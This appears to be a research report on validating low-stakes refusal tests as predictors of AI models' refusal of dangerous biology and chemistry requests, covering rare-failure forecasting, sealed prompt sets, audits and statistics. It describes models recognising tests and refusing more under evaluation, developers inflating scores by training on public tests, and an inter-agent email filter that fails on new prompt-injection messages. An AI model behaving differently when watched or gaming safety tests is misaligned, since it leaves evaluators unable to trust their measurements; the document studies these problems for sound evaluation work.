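Much of this risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows in a regular way as the number of prompts rises. If p is the highest probability expected among n prompts, −log(−log p) plotted against log n is roughly a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n.

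For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 prompts gets one once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). Testing ten times as many prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If that continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, or one try in 460, and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, or one try in 60.

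Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a single harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

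The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. It does not cover attackers who adapt to a model's replies, and it gives no reason to expect a forecast based on requests for insults to hold for requests about pathogens. But it could make direct tests of dangerous requests more informative. Two models that refuse every prompt in an ordinary test may still have very different chances of failing, and measuring those chances would show the difference.

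Measuring very small probabilities normally takes a huge number of replies. Angell and colleagues cut the number 10- to 20-fold by sampling from a deliberately less safe copy of the model, then weighting each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. They needed access to the model's weights, so outsiders could not use their method on a closed model.

### When a model recognises a test

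*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition makes the model more cautious, refusal tests will overstate how often it refuses real users.

Models often have some internal sign of whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They scored prompts from an honesty test and messages from real users by how test-like the models' activations were. They measured how well the scores separated the two groups by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and every model reached at least 0.7 at its best layer. But at most 6.1% of any model's replies gave even a weak sign that it suspected a test, and the internal score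 predicted those replies poorly. Counting the times a model mentions a test will therefore miss many cases where it has an internal sign of one.

Models may recognize refusal tests more easily than honesty tests. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3 as they responded to harmful requests. In 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the test, the models mentioned that they might be in a test.

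*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that models refuse more often when a prompt contains a cue that it is part of a safety evaluation. Across four models and six languages, adding such a cue raised refusal of harmful prompts by an average of 13.8 percentage points and refusal of benign prompts by 3.9. Refusals also rose when the cue did not contain the words "test" or "evaluation". An explicit cue is probably stronger than whatever a model would detect by itself, so the effect in an ordinary test may be smaller.

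Refusal rates also seem to depend on what a model thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 FORTRESS prompts, chosen because the model often recognised them as tests. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety. Part of the gap arises because some prompts both look more like safety tests and are easier to refuse. Giving every prompt equal weight narrows the gap to 38.8% against 73.6%. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about tests into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect, but their paper contradicts itself about the direction of that effect.

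Other experiments suggest that mentioning a test has little effect by itself. Jonnalagadda (2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing sentences that mention a test had limited effects on open models. Feng and colleagues suppressed the neurons in QwQ-32B that were most associated with mentioning a test. The model's refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4% even on SORRY-Bench questions where it mentioned no test with or without this change. Suppressing other neurons reduced the rate only to 54.5%.

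They then estimated what caused the fall across all the questions. Fewer mentions of a test explained only 4–10% of the fall, and about half came from the same neurons contributing directly to refusal. Unspoken recognition of the test could explain at most 39–47%. Experiments that make a model less aware of tests may also weaken refusal itself, so they can exaggerate how much that awareness affects refusal.

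Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, found that recognizing a test affected safety differently across models. They note that a model may comply more readily, rather than less, if it thinks its answer will have no real consequences.

The evidence on refusal is limited. It comes mostly from open models well behind the leading ones, and none of these studies compares the effect on mild requests with the effect on requests that experts judged dangerous. Reports about stronger models mostly concern other behaviour. For example, The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of evaluation awareness, but the test placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment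 because the model too often mentioned being tested.

If new training made a model better at recognizing tests, its refusal rates on mild and dangerous test requests could rise together without any change in how it treated real users. That shared error would inflate the association used to validate the mild tests. Training can change how often models recognize tests. OLMo 3 mentioned tests substantially more often after its final stage of reinforcement learning than before it. The effect is probably smaller where a separate filter does most of the refusing, since a filter usually judges the content of a request rather than the user's reasons. On heavily protected subjects, test recognition may therefore distort mild scores more than dangerous ones.

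Tools can change refusal too. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found that models with access to tools still distinguished harmful requests internally, but they had a different threshold for refusing and their refusals were easier to disrupt. Much of the change appeared as soon as the tools were available, before anyone told the model to use them. A test in an ordinary chat is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will respond, whether the requests are mild or dangerous.

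### Training on public tests

Developers can train on a public test's prompts deliberately, or by accident if text collected from the web contains them. The score can then rise without the model becoming more cautious about other requests.

A simple model shows how this weakens a correlation. Suppose general caution determines how often models refuse dangerous requests, while a low-stakes score depends on general caution plus training specific to that test. If the two influences are unrelated and have variances G and T, the correlation between the low-stakes score and dangerous refusal is:

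√(G / (G + T))

With no test-specific training, T is zero and the correlation is perfect. The correlation falls to 0.71 if differences in test-specific training spread the scores as widely as differences in caution do, and to 0.45 if they spread them twice as widely. A correlation measured when a test was new may therefore be much higher than the actual correlation a few years later.

To check whether models have learned the public test prompts, researchers can compare their scores on those prompts with their scores on new or private ones. Knight and colleagues kept a private set of FORTRESS prompts for this reason, as Marshall and colleagues did in BioTIER, but there is little published evidence on how far refusal scores fall. Angell and colleagues ran a similar test by paraphrasing prompts. The largest effects they found are consistent with models having learned the original wording, but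 picking the worst of 25 paraphrases would produce large effects anyway. Comparing the original with a typical paraphrase would be fairer.

Developers may be able to raise a model's safety score without seeing the test prompts. Deckenbach and colleagues' *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), which Feng and colleagues cite, links models' knowledge of how evaluations work to higher measured safety.

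A clearer example comes from a different kind of safeguard, a filter called DonkeyRail that is meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents by email. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, adjusted the filter's threshold until it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. On new kinds of request and email, it wrongly flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

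Training on public tests probably distorts scores on mild prompts more than scores on dangerous ones, because researchers publish mild prompts and usually withhold dangerous ones. A developer can still train a model on its own dangerous prompts, but that is less of a problem if the training also improves the model's refusal of prompts it has never seen.

### What a perfect score guarantees

DonkeyRail also had an almost perfect score on its original test, with an AUC of 0.998. But the labels in that test matched whether a message contained a stock phrase, not whether it spread an attack. Xiao checked whether messages made two later agents follow the malicious instruction. At its standard threshold, DonkeyRail missed 8 of the 19 messages that did and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. The new messages differed from the old ones in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the poor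 result.

Xiao then proved that even a perfect score against a proxy label guarantees nothing about the real target. The proof is short, and it applies equally to a filter for dangerous requests. Suppose the filter gives each request a suspicion score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test labels a request "bad" if its score is above 0.5. The filter's AUC on the test is 1. Now suppose the test's label matches real danger with probability a, whatever the score. Choose one truly dangerous request and one truly harmless one at random:

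- With probability a², the dangerous request is in the upper half and the harmless one in the lower half. The filter always ranks them correctly.
- With probability 2a(1 − a), both are in the same half. The filter ranks them correctly half the time.
- With probability (1 − a)², they are in the wrong halves. The filter always ranks them incorrectly.

The filter's AUC for real danger is therefore a² + a(1 − a), which equals a. If the labels match real danger half the time, a filter with a perfect test score does no better than chance. If they never match, it ranks every harmless request as more suspicious than every dangerous one.

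The proof shows only that a good test score is not, by itself, a reason to expect the result to carry over. It still can, and Xiao gives a condition under which it does. The suspicion scores of truly dangerous requests must be distributed much like those of requests labelled "bad", and the scores of truly harmless requests much like those of the rest. If the two distributions in each pair differ by no more than 0.05 in the probability they give to any set of scores, a perfect test result guarantees an AUC of at least 0.90 for real danger. To check this condition, researchers need to know which requests are truly dangerous, and a test made up only of mild requests cannot provide that information.

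## What study would show that a low-stakes test is valid?

To find out whether a low-stakes test predicts refusal of dangerous requests, researchers would have to send both low-stakes and dangerous requests to the same systems, before and after many different changes to their safeguards. Nobody appears to have published such a study, but most of what it requires already exists. Evaluators hold restricted sets of dangerous prompts, medical statisticians have worked out the analysis, and developers change their safeguards often.

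### Stating the claim

The researchers would first write down what the test is for and which changes they want to judge with it. A testable claim might read: "When a developer updates the refusal training of a general chat model, a rise of at least X points on this low-stakes test predicts a rise in refusal of plainly worded dangerous biology requests." This claim covers one kind of change, one kind of system and one dangerous subject. New filters and cybersecurity requests would each need a separate analysis.

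Besides inflating R², pooling different kinds of change can lead to bad decisions. Schultzberg simulated two classes of change, one modelled on small edits to a product's instructions and the other on swaps of the underlying model. The trial-level R² was 0.72 in one class and 0.02 in the other. A rule fitted to the pooled data was meant to keep the risk of approving a useless or harmful change below 5%. In the class with an R² of 0.02, 10.6% of the changes it approved were useless or harmful. A rule fitted to that class alone would have approved nothing without a direct test.

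Medical researchers sometimes rely on evidence from outside the class they are studying because they have no better data. *SPIRIT-Surrogate* quotes the plan of a heart failure trial that measured how far patients could walk in six minutes. The investigators took their threshold, a 40-metre improvement, partly from trials in a different disease, pulmonary arterial hypertension, because heart failure had no such data. A developer who judged a new filter by the record of past refusal training would be making a similar extrapolation.

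### Testing the same systems with both kinds of request

For each intervention, the developer would supply the system from before and after the change, including its filters. An evaluator would give both versions the low-stakes test and a *sealed test set*, which contains dangerous requests that an authorised evaluator holds and never publishes. Both tests should run on the same days and through the same interface, because three of the four models that Marshall and colleagues retested had changed by at least 12 points within weeks.

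The biology test BioTIER shows that a restricted set is practical. Marshall and colleagues varied the directness, length, tone and framing of their prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to alarming words. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a set of harmful requests cover each stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. They also recommend hiding both the requests and the method of writing them from the team that builds the safeguards.

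The evaluator should also send legitimate requests. An update that made a model refuse everything would raise its refusal rates on both mild and dangerous requests, and without legitimate requests the evaluator would count that as evidence that the low-stakes test is valid.

An intermediate set of mildly objectionable requests about biology would help to explain a negative result. If responses to requests for insults don't predict responses to requests about pathogens, the cause could be the difference in subject or in severity, and the intermediate set would help to tell which. The matched prompts in RefusalBench are a useful example. Weidener and colleagues checked that the prompts were of similar length across levels of risk and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level.

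### Choosing the interventions

The study needs model updates that change refusal rates by different amounts and in different directions. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* points out that validating a surrogate is quite different from an ordinary meta-analysis, which pools trials to estimate one effect more precisely. If every update raised refusal of mild requests by 5 points and refusal of dangerous requests by 3, pooling would give very precise averages, but it could not show whether a 10-point rise for mild requests goes with a larger rise for dangerous ones. The study should therefore include updates that weakened safeguards. Researchers might have to create some of these on purpose in a test copy of the model.

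The study should also include changes that the developer abandoned. A company's records tend to cover changes that passed some internal check, and this selection can make a surrogate look better than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true R² was 0.6, but the records contained only changes that had scored above average on the surrogate. The estimated R² was 1, because the usual correction for noise subtracted more variation than the selected records contained. The safest approach is to enrol each change before anyone has seen its results, as a clinical trial enrols patients.

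Interventions should come from several developers, since related models from the same developer often behave almost identically. Researchers could cheaply add more interventions by retraining open-weight models, but these models usually run without a provider's filters, so they would provide evidence only about changes in training.

### Fixing the analysis and checking its predictions

Researchers who can choose the grader, the exclusions and the formula after seeing the results can usually find some analysis in which the test appears to work. They should therefore register their plan beforehand, including how they will correct for noise. An ordinary public registry could reveal too much about dangerous requests. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry, with restricted access and an independent review of the methods before data collection starts.

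The plan also has to choose a scale for measuring changes in refusal. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are equal in percentage points, but the first removes a tenth of a model's failures and the second removes half. On an odds scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 68%. Odds are probably better for systems that already refuse most dangerous requests, though percentage points are easier to read.

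The most important check is whether the fitted relation predicts results that were not used to fit it. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* ran this check on cancer trials by leaving out one trial at a time, fitting an equation to the rest and predicting the missing trial's effect on survival. Every observed effect fell within its 95% prediction interval. The researchers then tested the equation on a Spanish trial from outside the data set. It predicted that treatment would cut the death rate by 47%, with an interval from 17% to 66%, and the actual cut was 62%.

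That counts as a success, but an interval that wide would have covered the effect of almost any useful drug. A refusal study should state in advance how narrow its intervals must be and how often they must contain the result. Schultzberg also suggests plotting the observed effects of the left-out interventions against the predicted ones. If the predictions are sound, the points should scatter around a line through zero with a slope of 1.

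Leaving out one intervention at a time is too lenient a test if the data still include similar interventions from the same developer. The researchers should also leave out all of each developer's interventions together. If the predictions then fail, the relation may hold only for developers whose past interventions are in the data.

Meeting a modest threshold would be weak evidence that a test is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues give an R² of 0.25 as an example threshold for safe stand-in tasks. At that level, the typical prediction error is only 13% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average.

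### A worked example

Suppose a study of past interventions finds the following relation, with gains in percentage points:

gain on dangerous requests = −4 + 0.6 × gain on mild requests

The actual gains scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer tries a new training method, and refusal of mild requests rises by 10 points. The predicted gain on dangerous requests is −4 + 6 = +2 points. The 95% interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 5, or about −8 to +12. The chance that the new method made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests is roughly one in three.

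The surrogate threshold effect is the mild gain at which the lower end of that interval reaches zero:

−4 + 0.6x − 9.8 = 0, so x = 23

If a model already refuses 93% of requests on a low-stakes test, its score can rise by at most 7 points, so the test cannot show a gain of 23 points. Even a perfect score would predict a gain of only 0.2 points on dangerous requests, with an interval from about −10 to +10. The low-stakes test could confirm improvements only if it were hard enough that models start at 77% or lower.

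In this example, a nearly saturated test could never confirm an improvement, but it could give warning of a serious weakening. The upper end of the interval drops below zero when mild refusal falls by about 10 points, and a test at 93% has room to fall that far.

The 23-point threshold assumes that the researchers know the line exactly. Suppose instead that they estimated it from a limited number of interventions, whose mild gains averaged 10 points with a standard deviation of 8:

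| Interventions in the study | Mild gain needed to predict a dangerous gain |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 23 points |
| 20 | about 26 points |
| 10 | about 35 points |

A developer who accepts a 10% chance that the change did not help would need a smaller gain, about 17 points if the line were known exactly. Measuring the new change's effect more precisely also reduces the gain needed. In the bladder cancer analysis, a treatment would need to cut recurrences and deaths by 54% in a small trial to predict a significant gain in survival, but by only 34% in a large one.

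### How many dangerous prompts are enough?

A sealed set with no failures can look more reassuring than it is. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it refuses all of n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent prompts, all refused | Highest plausible failure rate |
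|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its risk is about 3 divided by the number of patients. If a model refuses all 15 prompts in a test, the shortcut puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 20%, which is slightly too high because the sample is so small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more flexible formula that also works at confidence levels other than 95%. At 99% confidence, the same model could have a failure rate as high as 26%.

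Seven models refused all 15 should-refuse prompts in RefusalBench. By this calculation, any of them could still answer almost one in five requests of the same kind. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 prompts with no failures, or about 475 with one failure.

Weidener and colleagues sent each of those prompts five times, which gave 75 replies per model. Putting 75 into the formula would give a misleading limit of 4%, because repeating a prompt only shows how consistently a model responds to that prompt. A model could refuse all 15 prompts every time and still fail to refuse requests on a topic that none of them covers.

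Statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is how many times the evaluator sends each one, and ρ is how much replies to the same prompt agree, from 0 (no more than replies to different prompts) to 1 (completely). With 15 prompts, five runs and a ρ of 0.9, the effective size is about 16. More runs could never raise it above 15/0.9, or about 17. Repeats still help measure how often a model's replies to the same prompt differ, but adding prompts narrows the limit far more. Paraphrases have much the same weakness as repeats, because the underlying request is the same.

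Prompts also cluster by theme. Judging from the failures that Marshall and colleagues report, about 12 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts belong to the theme on which the best models did so badly. A random sample of 15 of the 398 would have had a 63% chance of including none from that theme. Showing that a system fails less than 1% of the time on every important subject would take around 300 prompts per subject.

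Detecting a change between two versions of a system takes fewer prompts if both versions get the same ones. Suppose an update raises refusal from 90% to 95% only by turning some answers into refusals. About 160 shared prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. With a separate set of prompts for each version, the same chance would require about 430 per version. A set of 15 is far too small, because each prompt accounts for almost 7 points of the refusal rate.

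All these figures assume that the sealed prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. Nobody can draw such a sample, because there is no available list of what attackers plan to ask. The limits therefore apply only to requests like those the experts wrote.

### Random audits after adoption

If the study succeeds and a developer starts using the low-stakes test to approve updates, an evaluator should run the sealed test on a random share of the approved updates. Otherwise, nobody would notice if the low-stakes test stopped predicting sealed test results.

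Schultzberg's simulation of a score that stopped tracking the benefit to users shows how much audits can help. With audits of 40% of the approved changes, the company discovered the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of changes. Over the rest of the simulation, it released 23 bad changes if it then suspended the approval rule, 31 if it instead added the audit results to the data and refitted the line, and 59 if it did no audits.

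Audits of refusal tests should happen at random times as well as after announced updates, because providers also change safeguards without saying so. If an evaluator has a one-in-four chance of running a sealed test each month, a weakened filter has an 18% chance of going unexamined for six months. That is uncomfortably high for a system that could help with a mass-casualty attack. The developer must not know which months the evaluator has chosen.

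Software companies may test hundreds of changes a year, but a developer might make only ten substantial changes to its biology safeguards. Auditing 40% of those would yield four results a year, too few to reveal a problem quickly, so the developer may as well run the sealed test on all ten.

### When is a milder substitute acceptable?

In their example of a safety case, Clymer and colleagues allow a developer to test with lower-risk requests, because showing the dangerous ones even to a red team can spread hazardous information. The developer must justify the substitution, and they suggest that one way is to show that it trains its safeguards to refuse the substitute requests as thoroughly as the original ones.

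This is a sensible minimum because it rules out a substitute that the developer has protected unusually well, which would make the whole system look safer than it is. But equally thorough training does not guarantee equally good results. A model trained on a thousand examples each of insults and requests about pathogens may learn to refuse every insult but still miss many of the pathogen requests, because insults are much easier to recognise. Equal training of the model is also poor evidence about a separate filter that covers only one of the two subjects. And a developer could satisfy the rule's literal wording by training equally hard on two subjects that have nothing else in common.

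A better justification would show that a model responds similarly to substitute requests and dangerous ones. Cleared testers could attack the model using a few matched pairs, each with one substitute and one dangerous request, and compare how long it takes to get a useful answer to each. They could then weaken the safeguards in a test copy of the model and check that both times fall. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison between public and withheld questions, before and after removing knowledge from a model.

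Clymer and colleagues also describe a more cautious kind of substitute, for risks that could lead to harm in too many ways to list. The developer picks a harmful task that is especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If people can't get past the safeguards for that task, they probably can't for the others. This is less demanding than predicting the refusal rate on dangerous requests, since the substitute only has to be at least as hard to safeguard as the other tasks. Borderline research requests might qualify, but requests for insults would not.

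### What the EU and the developers require

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. The chapter (European Commission, 2025) commits signatories to the principle that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work.

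One of the Code's appendices is more specific about testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires signatories to use methods that match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. A low-stakes refusal test probably could not satisfy this by itself, because a prediction with an interval from −8 to +12 points does not conclusively rule anything out, and people seeking weapons behave differently from testers asking for rude jokes.

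The Code is weaker on outside evaluation. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent evaluators test their models unless no qualified evaluator is available or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Companies show that similarity partly through comparable performance on benchmarks. If the benchmarks were saturated or covered mostly mild requests, two models could qualify as similar and still respond very differently to dangerous requests.

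Researchers have proposed more detailed guidance. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices intended to make results reproducible and applicable outside the test. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted a template for companies following the Code, with separate sections on how well safeguards work and on independent assessors. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, proposes combining tests of a model's abilities with safety benchmarks, and reserving the most rigorous and expensive safety tests for some models.

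Developers' frameworks mostly start from what a model can do. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.8 to be below its threshold for helping experts develop new biological weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though the model reached an alert threshold and the company added precautionary safeguards. Such judgements do not specify how a company should show that its protections work, or set a standard for replacing dangerous test requests with milder ones.

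### Who could run the study, and what could they publish?

Only developers can supply matching versions of their systems from before and after a change, but they should not hold the sealed prompts, because they could train on them, even by accident. Several developers should therefore work with an outside evaluator that holds the prompts, such as the UK AI Security Institute or SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER. For nuclear weapons, the evaluator would probably have to be a government agency whose staff have security clearances.

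Sending a sealed prompt through a developer's ordinary interface reveals the prompt to the developer. The evaluator could run the systems in a secure environment that keeps no logs the developer can read. Otherwise the evaluator would have to replace each prompt after sending it, which is expensive when experts must review every prompt.

The evaluator could safely publish a good deal:

- the low-stakes prompts, the grading instructions and the analysis plan
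- the number of sealed prompts and the broad subjects they cover
- each intervention's effect on mild and dangerous refusal, with its margin of error
- the fitted line, the threshold effect and the results for left-out interventions

A validation study should withhold the sealed prompts, the replies and any breakdown detailed enough to show an attacker where to look. Marshall and colleagues, for example, used a code instead of a name for the theme that most models missed. Whether to publish refusal rates for named systems is a harder question, because doing so presses developers to improve but also helps malicious users choose a model. The study can partly avoid this problem by publishing changes in refusal rates instead of the rates themselves, and by leaving out the systems' names.

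Readers would still have to take the sealed results on trust. The evaluator could reduce that problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the sealed set before testing, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the text. A second evaluator could also repeat part of the study with its own sealed prompts.

### Why not just test dangerous requests directly?

Anyone able to run this study already has dangerous prompts, permission to use them and access to the systems. One could object that they should skip the low-stakes test and measure how the systems respond to the dangerous prompts.

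The statistics support the objection. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that more data cannot remove all the error from a prediction based on an imperfect surrogate, whereas researchers can make a direct measurement as precise as they like by enlarging the trial. In the worked example, even the best possible low-stakes test leaves a standard error of 5 points. If an update changes a system's response to a fifth of the dangerous prompts, a direct test with only 80 prompts is equally precise, and one with BioTIER's 398 has a standard error of about 2 points.

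Direct testing also takes little work once the prompts exist, because software can send them and grade the replies. Developers have started to do this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives BioTIER results for a new model, Beam, which refused 64.6% of the hazardous prompts, the second-highest rate of the 13 models compared, and answered 97.2% of the legitimate ones. Those two figures are better evidence about biological misuse than any number of refusals to write insults, and publishing them did not require publishing any of the hazardous prompts.

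The main argument for using surrogates in medicine is that counting deaths takes years. Testing an AI model directly on dangerous requests takes days, so that argument mostly doesn't apply. An authorised tester therefore has no good reason to rely on mild requests when certifying a system or approving a major change to its safeguards.

Low-stakes tests are still useful to researchers who don't have access to sealed prompts. Researchers who do have access can use low-stakes tests as a harmless daily check between direct tests, because frequent use makes a sealed set less informative. Some dangerous subjects have no sealed set, and a low-stakes test can't be validated for them until somebody writes one.

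The study is therefore worth its cost mainly if many people without access would rely on the answer. A government institute with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it first on larger sealed sets covering more subjects, which it needs for direct testing anyway. If it also ran a low-stakes test alongside each direct test and kept the results, it would gradually collect the data for a validation study at little extra cost.
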